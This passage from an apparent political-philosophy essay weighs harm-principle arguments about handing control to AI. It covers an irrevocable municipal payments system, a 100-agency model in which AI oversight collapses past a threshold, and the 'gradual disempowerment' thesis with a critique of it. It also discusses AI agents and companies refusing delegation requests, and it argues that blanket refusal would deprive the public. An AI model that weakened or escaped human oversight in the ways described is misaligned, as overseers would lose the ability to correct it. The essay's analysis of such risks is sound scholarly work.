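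A less controversial argument is based on what could go wrong. The town will change. A factory may close, or the river may start to flood a neighbourhood that was dry when the treasurer designed the system. If the AI keeps paying for a marina instead of flood defences, people will lose their homes, which is a harm on anyone's definition. Some of those people may not have been born when she installed it. Feinberg thinks we can harm people who don't yet exist by starting a chain of events that will injure them, and Ten says the same about pollution.

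A small yearly risk becomes large if the arrangement never ends. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that the AI makes a disastrous spending decision that the council would have reversed. The chance of at least one such decision within forty years is then about 55% (1 − 0.98^40). If the council could revoke the AI's control, the AI might make the same bad decisions, but the council could step in before the worst of the damage.

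### One hundred agencies

Sometimes many people hand over control a little at a time, and nobody's contribution seems to harm anyone. Feinberg called this kind of harm accumulative. Kernohan, in *Rights against Polluters*, defines it as a harm that many people's actions cause together, although no single action is enough to cause it. For example, exhaust from a city full of cars can make the air unhealthy even though one car's exhaust doesn't.

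Suppose a country has 100 public agencies and an inspectorate that checks the decisions of any AI they use. The inspectorate borrows experienced staff from agencies that still do their work without AI, and it needs at least 60 such agencies to keep up. When an agency delegates its work to AI, it lets those staff go. So oversight works while up to 40 agencies have delegated their work, but fails for all of them once a 41st does.

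| Agencies that delegate in total | Does oversight survive? | Would it have survived if one of them had held back? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 | Yes | Yes |
| 41 | No | Yes |
| 42 to 100 | No | No |

Only the 41st delegation changes anything when it is made, but it would be unfair to put all the blame on the agency that made it. If exactly 41 agencies delegate, oversight would have survived had any one of them held back, including the first. If all 100 delegate, no single agency's restraint would have made a difference.

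Kagan (2011) discusses cases like this, in which the results are bad if enough people do something, but no one person's act seems to make a difference. He argues that there must be a threshold somewhere, so each person runs some risk of being the one who crosses it. Julia Nefsky objects that he too quickly dismisses cases in which no additional act makes a perceptible difference. The example of the agencies includes a sharp threshold, but real oversight might get slightly worse with each delegation, so that nobody could say when it had failed.

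Even with a sharp threshold, this way of calculating risk has the odd result that an agency has almost no reason to hold back when the country is almost certain to lose its oversight. The agency doesn't know what the others will do, and its decision makes a difference only if exactly 40 of the other 99 delegate. If each of them independently has a 40% chance of delegating, the chance that exactly 40 will do so is about 8%. If losing oversight would cost the public £1 billion, the agency's decision to delegate then has an expected cost of about £80 million, probably more than it would save. But if each of the others has a 90% chance of delegating, the chance that exactly 40 will do so is practically zero, and so is the expected cost of the agency's decision.

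Parfit suggested judging what people do together. In a passage that Vance (2025) quotes, he considers polluters whose individual effects nobody can perceive, and says it may help to remember that he is "a member of a group who together do great harm". This explains why 90 agencies that all delegate can't excuse themselves by blaming one another. It doesn't apply to an agency that delegates when no other agency plans to, because that agency doesn't yet belong to a harmful group.

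So refusing the first request would not by itself prevent any harm. Under Raz's principle, a state couldn't forbid the first delegation on its own, but could forbid it as part of a scheme to keep the total at or below 40. For accumulative harms, Feinberg recommends regulation that neither permits everything nor prohibits everything. The government might license 35 agencies to delegate, choosing those where AI would help the public most, and keep the other five places as a margin of safety. Kernohan argues that theories of rights, including Raz's, can't justify protecting people from public harms of this kind, and that regulators should concentrate on preventing harm to people's interests. Raz's harm principle can accommodate this because he defines harm by people's prospects rather than their rights.

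Unlike any single agency, an AI company whose agent serves all 100 agencies can't say that its choice makes no difference, because one rule decides all 100 requests. But an AI agent working inside one agency can't see how many others have delegated, so it can't refuse only the 41st. The company could keep count, but if the agencies used several companies, nobody would know the total without a public register. If, to be safe, a company refused every request, it would deprive the public of up to 40 useful delegations. It would do better to ask the government to set a limit.

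### Gradual disempowerment

Each agency at least made a decision that someone could have refused. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of whole societies without anyone asking for it and without any AI trying to seize power.

The argument starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want. They do so partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because they need human work. Firms need workers and customers, and customers have money mainly because they are paid to work. If AI does most of the work, people lose both kinds of influence. A strike achieves little when machines can replace the strikers, and a state that gets its money mainly from taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens.

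Kulveit and colleagues think ordinary incentives would push societies towards giving up human control. A firm that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't. Companies can copy an AI system cheaply, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers must follow labour laws and pay social security contributions for people, but face few equivalent costs for AI. People also stop learning skills that they expect machines to take over, which makes the machines more necessary.

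The paper describes two possible outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may remain prosperous but have less and less influence over the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials. Absolute disempowerment would clearly be a harm on Raz's view. Relative disempowerment is harder to classify, because someone with a generous basic income might have more ways to spend her life than her grandparents did. To call it a harm, Raz would need to show that having some say in how one's society develops is part of an autonomous life, or that others owe it to her.

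Almost all of this is argument, though the paper gives two figures for the United States. Consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed at around 60% for over a century. These figures support the claim that the economy depends on people now, but they don't show that people are losing influence. Labour's stable share might even suggest that people will adapt to AI as they did to earlier machines. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, while AI may come to do nearly all cognitive work better than people can. That is a prediction about AI's abilities and how firms will use them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) turns a similar scenario into a flowchart, in which capable AI spreads widely, displaces people from paid work and leaves them unable to afford necessities. The flowchart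 makes the steps easier to examine but adds no evidence that they will happen.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, credits such scenarios with taking society into account, but objects that they still treat technology as the main cause of everything else. In their feedback loops, each loss of human influence leads to another without resistance. Jedlička expects conflict, because people respond to what they believe is coming. Customers who think a bank will fail, for example, can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Workers who expect AI to replace them might similarly organise long before it could. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean an abrupt social change like this that people's expectations of advanced AI could set off.

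Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They argue that people might not manage to notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it. Companies that profit from replacing people could use their wealth to influence governments and public opinion, and those who resisted would lose out to those who didn't. The paper therefore does consider opposition, but it explains how resistance could fail without showing that it probably would.

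Jedlička seems right that the outcome is less certain than the scenario suggests. The critique also lists path dependence and lock-in among the social mechanisms that shape technology, and these could make a bad arrangement harder to leave. It relies mostly on historical analogies, which Jedlička describes as mainly heuristic. Neither paper measures whether people's influence has begun to fall, though Kulveit and colleagues call for research to estimate it. Researchers could start by measuring the share of tax revenue that comes from wages, or how often officials overturn an AI's decision.

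### How likely and how permanent?

A state doesn't have to be certain of a harm before it coerces someone to prevent it. Ten points out that the law may forbid driving at high speed through a busy street because every such drive is dangerous, even though some hurt no one. But Ten also holds that preventing harm doesn't automatically justify coercion, because the coercion may do more damage than it prevents.

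Feinberg's discussion of slavery contracts suggests a way to weigh wrongly refusing people against wrongly letting them be enslaved. Some people who agreed to slavery would do so voluntarily, but others would be mentally ill or desperate, and no test could reliably tell them apart. Feinberg considers the principle that it is better to wrongly refuse a hundred people than to wrongly let one be enslaved. If we take that ratio literally, a ban does more good than harm when more than about 1% of the people it stops would have agreed involuntarily.

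The man with the finances has less to lose than a slave, so the ratio should be lower. If wrongly letting someone give up his money for good is five times as bad as wrongly stopping him, a ban is justified only if more than one in six of those who ask don't really consent. Nobody knows the true proportion, but a government would have to find it out, and would need much stronger evidence to justify a ban here than in the case of slavery.

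Multiplying a harm's probability by its gravity gives strange results when the possible harm is enormous. Kulveit and colleagues think gradual disempowerment could plausibly end in human extinction. If extinction is bad enough, this calculation might seem to justify forbidding firms to automate anything, even if the chance of extinction is one in a million. The ban would still have to reduce the chance of extinction by more than it added other dangers, and a government with the power to police every office's software would itself be dangerous. Where nobody has measured the probability, the argument better supports measures that impose small burdens and that people can later undo.

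Irreversibility matters here because it removes the option of waiting. If a town can take back control of its payments system, the government can let it hand over control and step in if something goes wrong. Otherwise, the government must decide beforehand on the evidence it has. This is a good reason to accept weaker evidence of harm for an irrevocable step, but not a reason to restrict ordinary delegation.

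The claim that a harm is irreversible also needs support. Kulveit and colleagues argue that past regimes that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed because they still relied on people, and that a society run by AI might not have this weakness. This is plausible but untested, since no society has ever been run by AI.

### Would a revocation clause be enough?

Even a grave and likely harm may not justify coercion if something milder would prevent it. Feinberg's harm principle requires that there is probably "no other means that is equally effective at no greater cost ...", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

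A milder law for the treasurer's town could let AI approve all of the town's spending as long as the council can end the arrangement by voting to do so at two public meetings a month apart. One corrupt official couldn't end it alone, so the treasurer would get most of the protection she wants. Since this clause would prevent most of the harm, the state would have little justification for banning AI payments systems. Even if someone regards the agent's refusal as coercive, it also meets Feinberg's requirement quite well, because the agent refuses to build only the irrevocable version and offers to build a revocable one.

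The man could have the kind of contract Ten would enforce. It would lapse every year unless he renewed it, and he could end it sooner only with ninety days' notice. If his weak moments last longer than the notice period, he would bear some of the burden of a rule that mainly protects other people, and the state should admit this.

A revocation clause is useful only if people can act on it, and a council with no clerks left could not. The law might therefore require the town to run its payroll without the AI for one week each year. This would cost money and annoy the staff, but the town would find out whether it could still do the work itself.

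A clause in each of the 100 agencies' contracts would let the government bring the number that delegate back down to 40, if the agencies could rehire experienced staff and someone noticed that the inspectorate had failed. It wouldn't stop the 41st from delegating, so the agencies would still need a register and a limit.

The clause would help least against gradual disempowerment. A firm might be free to switch off its AI at any time but never do so, because its competitors would undercut it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* suggests managing much of this risk downstream, by shaping how societies integrate AI and making sure people's needs are met. This could mean paying people an income that doesn't depend on wages. Raz accepts taxes that protect everyone's autonomy, and voters could repeal the measure if they thought it was a mistake.
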